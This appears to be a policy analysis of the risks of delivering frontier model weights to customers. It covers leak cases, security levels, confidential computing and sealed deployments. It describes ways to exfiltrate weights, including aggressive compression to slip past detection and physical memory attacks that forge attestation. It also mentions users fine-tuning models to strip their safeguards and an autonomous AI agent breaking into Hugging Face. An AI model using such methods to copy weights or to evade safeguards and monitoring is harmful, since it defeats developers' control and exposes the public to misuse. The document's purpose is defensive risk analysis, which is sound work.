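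At a weapons laboratory, the staff have security clearances and the computers are on a closed network. A malicious employee may already know more about nuclear weapons than the model does, so a copy of the weights adds little risk in that field. It could add much more in hacking or biology, where a nuclear physicist may know very little. Filtering the training data also protects less here, because a laboratory with secret research may hold the kind of information the developer filtered out.

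On a closed network, readable weights should be compared with a sealed machine inside the laboratory, which runs the model without exposing its weights. Readable weights let the laboratory retrain and copy the model, and it should have to show that it needs to do so. The developer and the customer may also disagree about what counts as misuse. A government could authorise a cyber operation that the developer's policy forbids, and the developer would not find out unless someone told it. OpenAI's promised review of use cases at Los Alamos therefore matters.

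A developer that supplies an unknown reseller doesn't know who the final users will be or how many there will be. Suppose that 10 people at a hospital can open the files, while a reseller supplies 2,000 people who are each ten times as likely to attempt serious harm. If the copy would help each of them equally, the reseller adds 2,000 times as much risk as the hospital. One buyer who removes the safeguards can also pass the altered model to many others. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

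*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and modifying the largest models takes expensive computers and expert staff, which stops many potential attackers. A buyer who can afford a private delivery can usually afford both. A reseller can instead sell hosted access with the developer's filters and monitoring in place. A developer should therefore refuse to give an unknown reseller the weights of a model that is dangerous without safeguards.

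### What the customer can learn by inspecting the model

Access to the weights also has safety benefits. Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, note that outsiders with the weights can look for flaws, check the developer's claims and run realistic attacks. Some research into how models work is impossible through an ordinary interface. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a downloadable model whose release let independent researchers study a system close to the leading ones.

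Private delivery provides less of this benefit than public release, because only one customer can inspect the model, it may lack the specialists to do so, and confidentiality terms may stop it from publishing what it finds. A customer's wish for an inspection is a good reason to arrange access for inspectors, but it rarely justifies a permanent copy. A hospital can learn most of what it needs by testing the model's answers on its own cases, which hosted access allows. A weapons laboratory has a stronger reason to want the weights, because it has skilled staff and may need to know why a model reached a conclusion. Even then, the developer could first give independent auditors full access on machines it controls, as Bengio and colleagues suggest for models awaiting public release.

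### Whether comparable models are already available

A customer may argue that refusing to deliver weights achieves little if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, and for some models this is right. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared downloadable models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the long ones. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The downloadable models were also cheaper to run, and their safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

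Delivering a model no better than GLM-5.2 at hacking would therefore add little cyber risk. The institute tested only cyber skills, so a developer would need a separate comparison for biology.

The argument is much weaker for the newest models. The AI Security Institute warns that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. One of its long tests is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported in April. Even GPT-5.6 Sol failed a harder test, Zero Energy, every time.

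The lag between the newest models and downloadable ones gives companies time to fix their defences before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. Delivering the newest weights to a careless customer could shorten that time. The developer could instead deliver an older model, or wait until downloadable models have caught up.

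Bengio and colleagues also object to judging each release only against what already exists, because a series of small increases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable by itself. If each developer justifies a delivery by pointing to a slightly weaker model that is already available, the baseline for comparison keeps rising.

The reply also weakens the customer's case, because a customer that can download a comparable model doesn't need the delivery. If no downloadable model is good enough, the customer should explain which abilities it needs that those models lack, and the developer can then check whether those are the dangerous ones.

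## How does delivery change the chance that the weights leak or are stolen?

A developer that hosts its own model has to protect the weights in its own data centres and those of its cloud providers. Each private delivery adds another site, its staff and its suppliers to secure, and a thief needs to get past only one of them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), describes 38 ways of gaining access to a model's weights. One is to look for an extra copy with weaker protection.

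A customer's suppliers may have access to the weights without the developer knowing. Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines, then used it to reach customer data. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, had to find out whether the intruders had seen its own customers' data. If a developer had delivered weights to a business in Notion's position, a breach at a cloud company the developer had no contract with could have exposed the weights.

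### How small risks add up

If every site has the same yearly chance *p* of a leak, and leaks at different sites are independent, then for *n* sites over *t* years:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If 20 customer sites each had a 2% chance of a leak in any year, the chance that all 20 would get through a year without one would be 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance of at least one leak would therefore be about 33% in one year and 70% over three years. Leaks from the developer's own systems would add to this risk. The 2% is invented, since nobody has enough data to estimate the real figure for a typical customer, so the example shows only how the risk grows with the number of sites and years.

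In practice, some sites are also riskier than others. Suppose 19 of the 20 have a 1% yearly chance of a leak and one careless customer has a 20% chance. The average is still about 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about a third. Refusing the careless customer would cut the chance of at least one leak to 17%, while refusing one of the careful ones would barely change it. Screening out weak sites can therefore reduce the risk more than limiting the number of good ones.

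Leaks at different sites may not be independent. Customers may use the same cloud provider or the same installation software from the developer, so one flaw could expose them all, and an attacker who succeeds at one site can try the same method at the next. If each of the 20 sites still had a 2% chance of a leak but they always failed together, the chance of at least one leak would be only 2% a year. But a shared weakness may well raise the chance at every site, because it makes the whole group a more attractive target.

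The period over which a leak matters depends on the harm. A leak adds less to misuse once anyone can download a comparable model. If one became available six months after delivery, the relevant figure for misuse in the example would be the chance of a leak in those six months, about 18%. The developer's commercial losses could continue for longer.

### Leaks by people who were given the files

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy publicly online. RAND says that models that were leading at the time have leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice, citing this leak and a later one from Mistral.

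The Mistral leak is closer to an ordinary private delivery. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A link appeared the same day on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat, users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

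A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model. The copy was compressed by quantization and carried a watermark. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it nonetheless equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests.

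Mistral left the files up. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but by then somebody had already made an uncompressed version. In the discussion under his comment, *Might consider attribution*, users wrote that people had converted the model back to 16-bit numbers several times and could train it further. Conversion makes fine-tuning easier, though it can't restore the precision lost in rounding. Within days there were many copies of the leaked model, in several formats.

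Neither of Mistral's precautions prevented the leak. The compressed copy was good enough to be worth sharing, and the watermark didn't deter the employee, who may not have known about it. Mensch did not say whether Mistral used the watermark to trace the source. A background check would probably not have flagged someone who leaked out of enthusiasm. Letting fewer people copy the files might have helped.

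### Thefts by outsiders

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with this if "theft" means a break-in by an outsider, because those copies apparently came from authorised recipients. The distinction hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to deliver weights, since strangers get the files either way. The two known leaks suggest that recipients are a likelier source than outsiders, but two cases are few, and a model posted online is much easier to notice than one stolen in secret.

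The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that the most skilled attackers often stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may not withstand the strongest attackers.

Several breaches in 2026 came closer to the weights. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* dates the first, again at Mistral, to May. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that a group called TeamPCP offered about 5 gigabytes of files from 450 code repositories for $25,000, and threatened to publish them if nobody paid. The group had gained access by tampering with a widely used software package. It said the files included code for training, delivering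 and running models. Mistral confirmed a breach of a code management system, but said the intruders had not reached its hosted services or research environments.

Five gigabytes can hold a model of only about 10 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, so the stolen data can't have included a large model. Code for running a model would still be useful to someone who obtained the weights separately.

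In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with the public models on its site.

The Fireworks breaches in October are the closest to a confirmed theft of weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights and says that the criminals wanted access credentials to resell. They may therefore have come across the weights by accident. The reports don't identify the models, but Notion used Fireworks to run downloadable ones, so some of the stolen files may have been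 variants of models that anyone could already get.

In these cases, criminals repeatedly got into companies that build, store or run models, often through a supplier. None of the cases is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's finished weights.

Hosting doesn't fully prevent copying. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six China-based companies of using large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Unlike taking the weights, which gives someone the whole model at once, distillation usually produces a weaker model and takes many requests, which the developer has a chance to notice and block.

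### Unauthorised use of a hosted model

In April 2026 a handful of people in a private online chat got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, partly from information leaked from another company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

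The group did not have the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by changing credentials or closing the vendor's environment. Mistral could not end access this way after its leak, even though it found out within days.

However, a developer can withdraw access only after it notices the problem. The Mythos group had been using the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story later that month. Criminals also steal ordinary customers' access to hosted models. According to Greig, an investigation by Google and its security firm Mandiant found fraudulent charges at some organisations of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total before the organisations cut off the access.

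David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. If Anthropic had sent each company the weights instead, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 55% at the invented rate of 2% per site.

### What security a customer would need

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

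| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
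| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". It still is, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a more detailed plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is a first draft of requirements that they hope developers can meet by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in small, isolated parts of a closed network, each inside a single building. These parts run only approved code and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. The draft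 is for developers that are close to automating AI research, and few customers could build anything similar.

The hardware is also unfinished. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protections in commercial AI chips are not designed to stop physical attacks, which is a serious gap when the machine is in someone else's building. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important work in AI security, with help from more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere. It places confidential computing fourth and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights eighth. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but the ranking came from the wider group.

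RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its framework beyond weights, proposing five similar levels for a developer's methods and know-how. These can leak through code, documents or even a short conversation, so a delivery that includes training code and detailed documentation puts some of that know-how at risk too.

Attackers have probably changed more than the security levels have. RAND categorizes attacks by the people, money and experience behind them. If criminals get tools as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra was in the AI Security Institute's tests, a small group could attempt attacks that once took a large one. A site built to SL2 would then face more attacks that it wasn't designed to stop.

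Customers can use the same scale, because RAND's framework also covers models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Most established businesses could meet SL1. With steady effort many could meet SL2, which mainly requires them to apply current good practice everywhere. But SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An insider caused the Mistral leak, the clearest precedent, so a customer needs at least SL3 to guard against that kind of leak.

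SL3 is much harder to reach. It includes meeting a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive information, testing continuously for weaknesses, and having security staff who have dealt with advanced attackers. A large bank or defence contractor might reach it, but an ordinary hospital probably couldn't. A weapons laboratory may already have many of the SL4 measures, such as isolated networks and strict control of devices.

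SL3 also conflicts with merging or retraining a model, which is one of the main reasons for wanting full model access. SL3 requires authorised staff to use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, but the people who merge or retrain a model need to handle the files directly. The customer can limit the problem by giving a few administrators direct access and everyone else an interface. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access must fall to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

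A developer should judge the protection of its model by the weakest site that holds a copy. If the developer has reached SL3 but delivers the weights to a customer at SL2, a thief only has to get past the customer's SL2 defenses.

### How compression makes theft easier

A large file takes a long time to send secretly over a network, and the transfer may attract attention. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this protection would remain if a thief compressed the weights first. Ordinary compression shrinks a model by a factor of only about 4, because the model has to run well immediately afterwards. The paper reports that a thief who accepts a damaged copy and repairs it later with further training can compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100.

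The evidence is better for the lower end of that range. At about 16 times compression, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5%. The training used to repair the model after compression took about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2%, at only about 7 times compression, although it received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160 times may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test the model's answers.

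To estimate the effect on theft, they assume that an attacker is already inside a hosting server but can send out only a limited amount of data each day without standing out. In simplified form:

days needed = compressed size ÷ amount that can leave unnoticed each day

chance of escaping detection = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

The example model has 1.8 trillion parameters, and the daily chance of detecting the theft is 0.1%. Under the highest assumptions for a text-only service, stealing the full file would take about 6,000 days, and the thief would have a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the file to 1/32 of its size would cut the time to about 188 days and raise that chance to 83%. If the service also sends out images, the theft would take about 118 days without compression and less than four days with it.

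These figures depend heavily on the inputs. The example assumes that 32-fold compression would work on a model hundreds of times larger than those tested, and that working faster would not make the thief easier to detect. The more reliable, general conclusion is that a developer or customer should not count on the size of the weights to prevent theft.

Unlike a public service, a hospital that runs a model only for its own staff may have no reason to let the machine send anything to the internet, so it can block all outgoing connections. An employee could still copy the weights to a portable drive, without needing to compress the file.

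### Forensic watermarks

Brown and colleagues also tested training a model to resist compression as a defence, but this made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They considered rearranging the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but found that an attacker could work around this. They were most positive about forensic watermarks, hidden marks that identify the source of a leaked copy.

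The developer adds the mark by slightly changing randomly chosen weights, and the pattern of changes encodes a message. The 128-bit message used in the test was long enough to give every copy its own identifier and record when and where the developer made that copy. An error-correcting code keeps the message readable even if later training damages part of it. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia chip. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the researchers recovered the whole message.

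This result is promising, but the test was narrow. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer of the model and did not deliberately try to remove the mark. The fine-tuning was also light. Repairing their compressed models took at least 50 million tokens, more than 40 times as many as the fine-tuning used, so the test does not show that a mark would survive compression and repair.

A mark has limited uses even if nobody can remove it. The developer must first find the leaked copy, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to post one online. The mark identifies the customer whose copy leaked, but it can't show which employee was responsible or whether an outsider stole the files. It is most useful when the developer tells the customer's staff about it in advance, because people who know a leak is traceable have a reason to be careful. It can also support a claim for damages.

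## Can a model run at the customer's site without the customer being able to copy it?

It can, as long as the people who might copy it have only ordinary access to the machine. A sealed on-site deployment works well against an employee with a portable drive, but much less well against someone who can open the server and attach laboratory equipment to it.

### How the seal works

Encryption normally protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. To use the file, the computer has to decrypt it, and an administrator can then read it from memory. Confidential computing gives a program its own region of memory, which the processor encrypts or isolates so that even an administrator can't read it.

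A typical sealed deployment has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its premises and keeps the decryption key. The encrypted file can travel on an ordinary drive, since it is useless without the key.
2. When the machine starts up in the customer's building, the processor calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it loads. Changing one line of that software changes the hash.
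3. The processor puts the hashes in a report and signs it with a private key that the chip's maker built in. This is called attestation. The AI chip produces a similar report about itself.
4. A key service, which holds the decryption key, checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match software the developer has approved. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then sends the key in a form that only the protected program can open.
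5. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests. The customer's staff see prompts and answers, but not the weights.

The approved software can include the developer's filters, which a customer with readable weights could switch off. On a sealed machine, removing a filter changes the software's hash, so the key service doesn't release the key and the model won't start.

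Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software has bugs. A bug in the approved program could let a user read protected memory, and the signed report would still look normal.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever runs the key service decides whether the model starts. If the developer runs it, the developer can withdraw the model by refusing the next request for a key. A cloud company can also run the service on the developer's behalf, or a neutral third party can do so under agreed rules. If the customer runs the service, the seal gives the developer almost no protection, because the customer can approve software that copies the weights.

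An air-gapped network can't reach an outside key service, so the service has to be on site. The developer could install it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box for storing keys, and load the key during a visit. Someone then has to bring in updated lists of approved software and of chips whose signatures can no longer be trusted. The module is also another device in the customer's possession.

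The developer can make an offline key expire, but a longer period before expiry helps the customer and weakens the developer's control. With a 90-day key, a developer that wanted to withdraw the model might have to wait 90 days, and a customer whose developer went bankrupt would have at most 90 days to find a replacement. The machine also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back.

### Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

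The most prominent new product of this kind is AI Factories, which Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced in December 2025 (AWS, 2025). AI Factories are AWS computing systems installed in a customer's own data centre. On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Claude would run in them, the first time Claude had been available on customers' premises. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

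The customer provides the space, electricity and cooling. AWS provides the AI chips (its own Trainium or Nvidia's), network, storage and software. AWS runs the whole system and says that only its own personnel may do so. Installation takes about three to six months once the building is ready. The system serves one customer or a group the customer chooses, such as several government agencies. Customers can also ask for local operating staff of a certain nationality or with a security clearance.

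Staff use the models through Amazon Bedrock, the service that already offers them in Amazon's cloud. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as available, with Fable limited to some regions. Amazon said the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and the oil company Petrobras were looking to use Claude this way.

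An AI Factory stays connected to a "parent" AWS region, a group of Amazon's own data centres, so it isn't air-gapped. Administrators manage it through that region's ordinary tools. Prompts and answers stay in the customer's building unless the customer connects other cloud services. In *Claude on-premises*, Cornelißen (2026) found no description from AWS or Anthropic of running the system without a network. A weapons laboratory with a classified network would need a different system.

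### Protecting the customer's data is different from protecting the weights

Amazon's main security claim is "Zero Operator Access", which relies on the AWS Nitro System, a set of chips and low-level software that isolates customers' work. AWS says its staff have no way to log in to the underlying machines, read their memory or open the customer's encrypted storage. The newest version, Nitro v7, extends this to Trainium and Nvidia AI chips. On its product page, AWS promises that "no one, including AWS" can access the customer's sensitive workloads. Amazon also says that model providers can't see customer content and that nobody uses it to train models.

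All these promises protect the customer from AWS and Anthropic. Amazon has published much less about protecting a developer's weights from the customer. It says AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic" but doesn't describe those requirements. According to *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), Amazon also said that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic allowed the deployment.

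Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that the weights are well protected, since Anthropic has the most to lose if they leak and presumably saw technical details that outsiders haven't. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to agree. Сизов points out that companies are increasingly running downloadable models on their own hardware, and that AI Factories make Claude available in data centres that could not otherwise run a closed model.

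The customer's lack of administrator access is probably an important part of the protection. AWS already runs Claude in its own data centres, so Anthropic isn't trusting a new operator. The main new risk is that the machines are in someone else's building.

Encryption keys also cause confusion. AWS lets customers control the keys that encrypt their data, and even keep those keys outside Amazon's cloud. A customer can therefore truthfully say that it "holds the keys" without controlling the key to the weights. Cornelißen found no statement on who owns the weights in an AI Factory, and nothing to suggest that customers can take them away.

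Independent checks also mostly cover the customer's data. AWS says NCC Group, an outside security company, validated the Nitro System's design, but NCC Group published that review in 2023, before Nitro v7. Cornelißen found no independent test of the current access claim. It is also legally unsettled how far US authorities could use the CLOUD Act, a law on data that American companies control, to demand data from a machine that AWS says it can't read.

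Keeping prompts from the developer reduces safety, because the developer can't check them for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a partial solution for hosted models, which is to store the data used to detect misuse in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic listed Bedrock among the supported services but didn't mention AI Factories separately. A similar arrangement could work on a sealed machine if the developer's monitoring software ran inside the seal and could send out alerts. On an air-gapped network, someone at the customer would have to pass the alerts on.

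### How Google's and Apple's systems differ

Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's data centre. One edition is air-gapped and never needs to contact Google. When Google and Nvidia announced the Gemini version in April 2025, they said it would use the confidential computing features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia said nobody would be able to view or change the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, and the model's owner would be able to prevent unauthorised access to the model. This claim about the weights is clearer than Amazon's, but it is also a supplier's own description.

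Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses similar technology to hide users' requests from Google and anyone else with access to the machines, but Apple makes no specific promise about protecting the weights.

| | AWS AI Factories | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped edition | Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the machines in its building | Customer | Customer | Google |
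| Who runs the system | AWS | Google, a partner or the customer | Google runs the hardware; Apple controls the software |
| Outside connection | To an AWS region, for management | None needed | To Apple users' devices |
| What the published claims protect | Customer's data | Customer's data and the model | Apple users' data |

Apple's design is still useful to a developer that wants to protect weights, because it doesn't depend on confidential computing working perfectly. Apple treats every layer of software, including the parts outside the protected region, as a possible threat to users, and gives no layer special access. It keeps the most important keys in a separate protected program that receives no outside input.

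Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent companies for any component that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker who extracted one maker's signing key would still need the other's. Apple also promises to publish the software for inspection and to let security researchers test live machines. A developer of sealed deployments could adopt most of these measures, though publishing the software might reveal how its model works.

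### The customer has the machine

Chip makers developed confidential computing mainly for public clouds, where a customer wants protection from other customers and from the cloud company's remote administrators. The machines are in a guarded data centre that few people can enter. In a sealed on-site deployment, the person who might want to steal the model weights may own the building and have months alone with the hardware.

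In autumn 2025, three teams of university researchers published attacks that each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory chips.

Researchers from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham built such a device for about $50 and called their attack Battering RAM. The device passed signals through normally until it was switched on, then redirected them to give an attacker access to protected data. The attack worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used forms of protection, on servers with older DDR4 memory.

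WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also targeted SGX on DDR4 memory, but only observed the traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover an attestation key. TEE.fail, by a group that included some of the same researchers, later extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and to the current Intel and AMD protections. Each setup cost less than about $1,000.

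The attacker needed physical access to the server and, in general, administrator control over its ordinary software. A customer that owns and runs its own server can have both, unlike an outsider on the internet. In an AI Factory, the server is in the customer's building but AWS controls the software, which makes an attack harder.

Extracting an attestation key is worse than reading some protected memory, because the attacker can then sign a false report that approved software is running on protected hardware. A key service that trusts the report will send the decryption key for the weights to software the attacker chose. TEE.fail also used forged Intel reports to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips, because that protection depends partly on the main processor.

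Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such physical attacks, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. Nvidia said that physical security at the site and the processor's own protections would reduce the risk. These replies are reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre but not much help to a developer whose customer has the machine. The weakness is also hard to remove with an update. Encryption that never encrypts the same data the same way twice, and that detects altered memory, takes extra storage and slows the machine. Makers had given up some of that protection so the technology would work with large amounts of memory.

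A developer can add its own physical protections, such as locked cabinets, cameras and switches that erase the keys when someone opens the case. Fitting a device between a processor and its memory normally requires turning the server off, so an unexplained shutdown could trigger an inspection before the key service releases another key. The service can also accept reports only from registered machines, much as Apple records every Google machine in its system. This stops a thief from using a key extracted from an unregistered server, but not one extracted from a registered server.

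These measures make an attack slower and easier to notice, but an attack is still possible, especially on an air-gapped network, where the developer may not learn about a shutdown until weeks later.

### Releasing altered weights instead

Some researchers have tried to protect weights without special hardware. In a secure weight release scheme, the developer alters the weights so that the model still gives the right answers, but nobody can work out the original weights. The customer can run the altered version on any computer.

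Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, argue that weight release schemes have mostly relied on informal claims of security, and set out precise definitions. A scheme is correct if the released weights give practically the same answer as the original weights for any input. They define security as a series of games that an attacker should have almost no chance of winning.

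| Security property | What the attacker receives | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | *W′* | Produces numbers practically the same as *W* |
| Efficient inference | *W′* and an input | Gets the right answer with less computing than *W′* is meant to need |
| Indistinguishability | *W′* and two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data | Guesses which set *W′* came from more often than by chance |

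Efficient inference matters because some developers want the free version to run slowly, so that customers will pay for a faster one. Security against efficient inference also implies security against weight recovery, because an attacker who could recover *W* with little computation could run it at full speed and win the efficiency game. Recovering *W* would also win the guessing game, because the attacker could compare it with the two candidates.

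Yang and colleagues applied the definitions to TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024 that was supposed to hide the weights, prevent fine-tuning and make the model run up to eight times slower. It alters layers in which the model adds a number *b*, called a bias, to an incoming value, applies a fixed curve called an activation function, and multiplies the result by a weight *W*. TaylorMLP hides *W* and *b*. In their place it publishes several coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a curve near a chosen point *z*:

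coefficient *n* = *W* × (*n*th derivative of the curve at *z* + *b*) ÷ *n*!

Each coefficient mixes the secret weight with the secret bias, so neither is visible. However, the same *W* appears in every coefficient for that weight. Multiplying two of them by their factorials and dividing one by the other cancels it:

(*p*! × coefficient *p*) ÷ (*q*! × coefficient *q*) = (*p*th derivative at *z* + *b*) ÷ (*q*th derivative at *z* + *b*)

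The attacker knows everything on the left, and the curve is public, so a computer can search for the value of *z* + *b* that makes the two sides equal. Putting that value back into the first formula gives *W*.

The attack worked on all six models tested, which had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. It recovered at least 99.76% of the altered weights, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of the original. The attack on the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without an AI chip. Yang and colleagues estimated that renting a similar machine would cost no more than 22 cents.

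This result breaks one scheme, and a better one may be possible. Yang and colleagues recommend that future designers prove security from well-studied mathematical assumptions and invite people to attack the scheme before anyone uses it. Inviting attacks early matters because a developer can't replace altered weights that customers already have. Someone who kept a TaylorMLP file can now recover the original weights.

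Unlike a sealed machine, a scheme that passed all three tests would still let the customer copy *W′* and give it to anyone, and each recipient could run it without filters. The tests also don't directly measure whether someone can fine-tune the released model for harmful purposes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could train a smaller, faster model on the released model's answers. These schemes are therefore better suited to protecting a developer's commercial advantage than to preventing misuse.

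### Encrypted computation and split models

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In principle, the customer's machine could run a model whose weights always stayed encrypted, even in memory, so the attacks on memory chips would reveal nothing useful. The answers would be encrypted too, and someone with the key would have to decrypt them. If the developer did that, the customer would depend on the developer for every answer.

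A related method, secure multiparty computation, splits the calculation among several computers so that none has access to all the secret data. Yang and colleagues say both methods take orders of magnitude more resources than running a model normally. PUMA, a multiparty system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Neither method is practical yet for a large model that people use interactively.

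Split inference is faster. The customer runs some of the model's layers, the developer runs the rest, and the two exchange intermediate results. The customer never has the whole model, and the developer can stop answering at any time. But a language model must finish each token before starting the next, so every token requires at least one trip across the network. If a trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes an extra 50 seconds. The intermediate results can also reveal parts of the prompt, and the method can't work on an air-gapped network.

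### Who can still get the weights, and what the customer gives up

A sealed machine would probably have prevented the Mistral leak. The employee responsible had a model file that would run anywhere, whereas a file copied from a sealed machine stays encrypted. The seal also protects against a stolen drive, a careless backup and a hacker who takes over the customer's network. It gives an ordinary company some of the protection against insiders that RAND's SL3 requires, without the company having to build all of that protection itself.

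The seal offers much less protection against a skilled insider who can work on the server undisturbed, and a developer should assume that a well-funded intelligence service could eventually break it. The attacks of 2025 required expertise but little money.

The seal also doesn't prevent misuse through the normal interface. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past the filters can use the model for harm without seeing the weights. A customer can also distil the model, and the developer may not notice because it can't see the traffic. The approved software could limit the number of requests, which would slow distillation.

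A sealed machine also leaves the customer dependent on its supplier. Cornelißen writes that AI Factories are much better at preventing the provider from seeing a company's data, but not at ensuring that the company can carry on if the provider is no longer willing or allowed to serve it.

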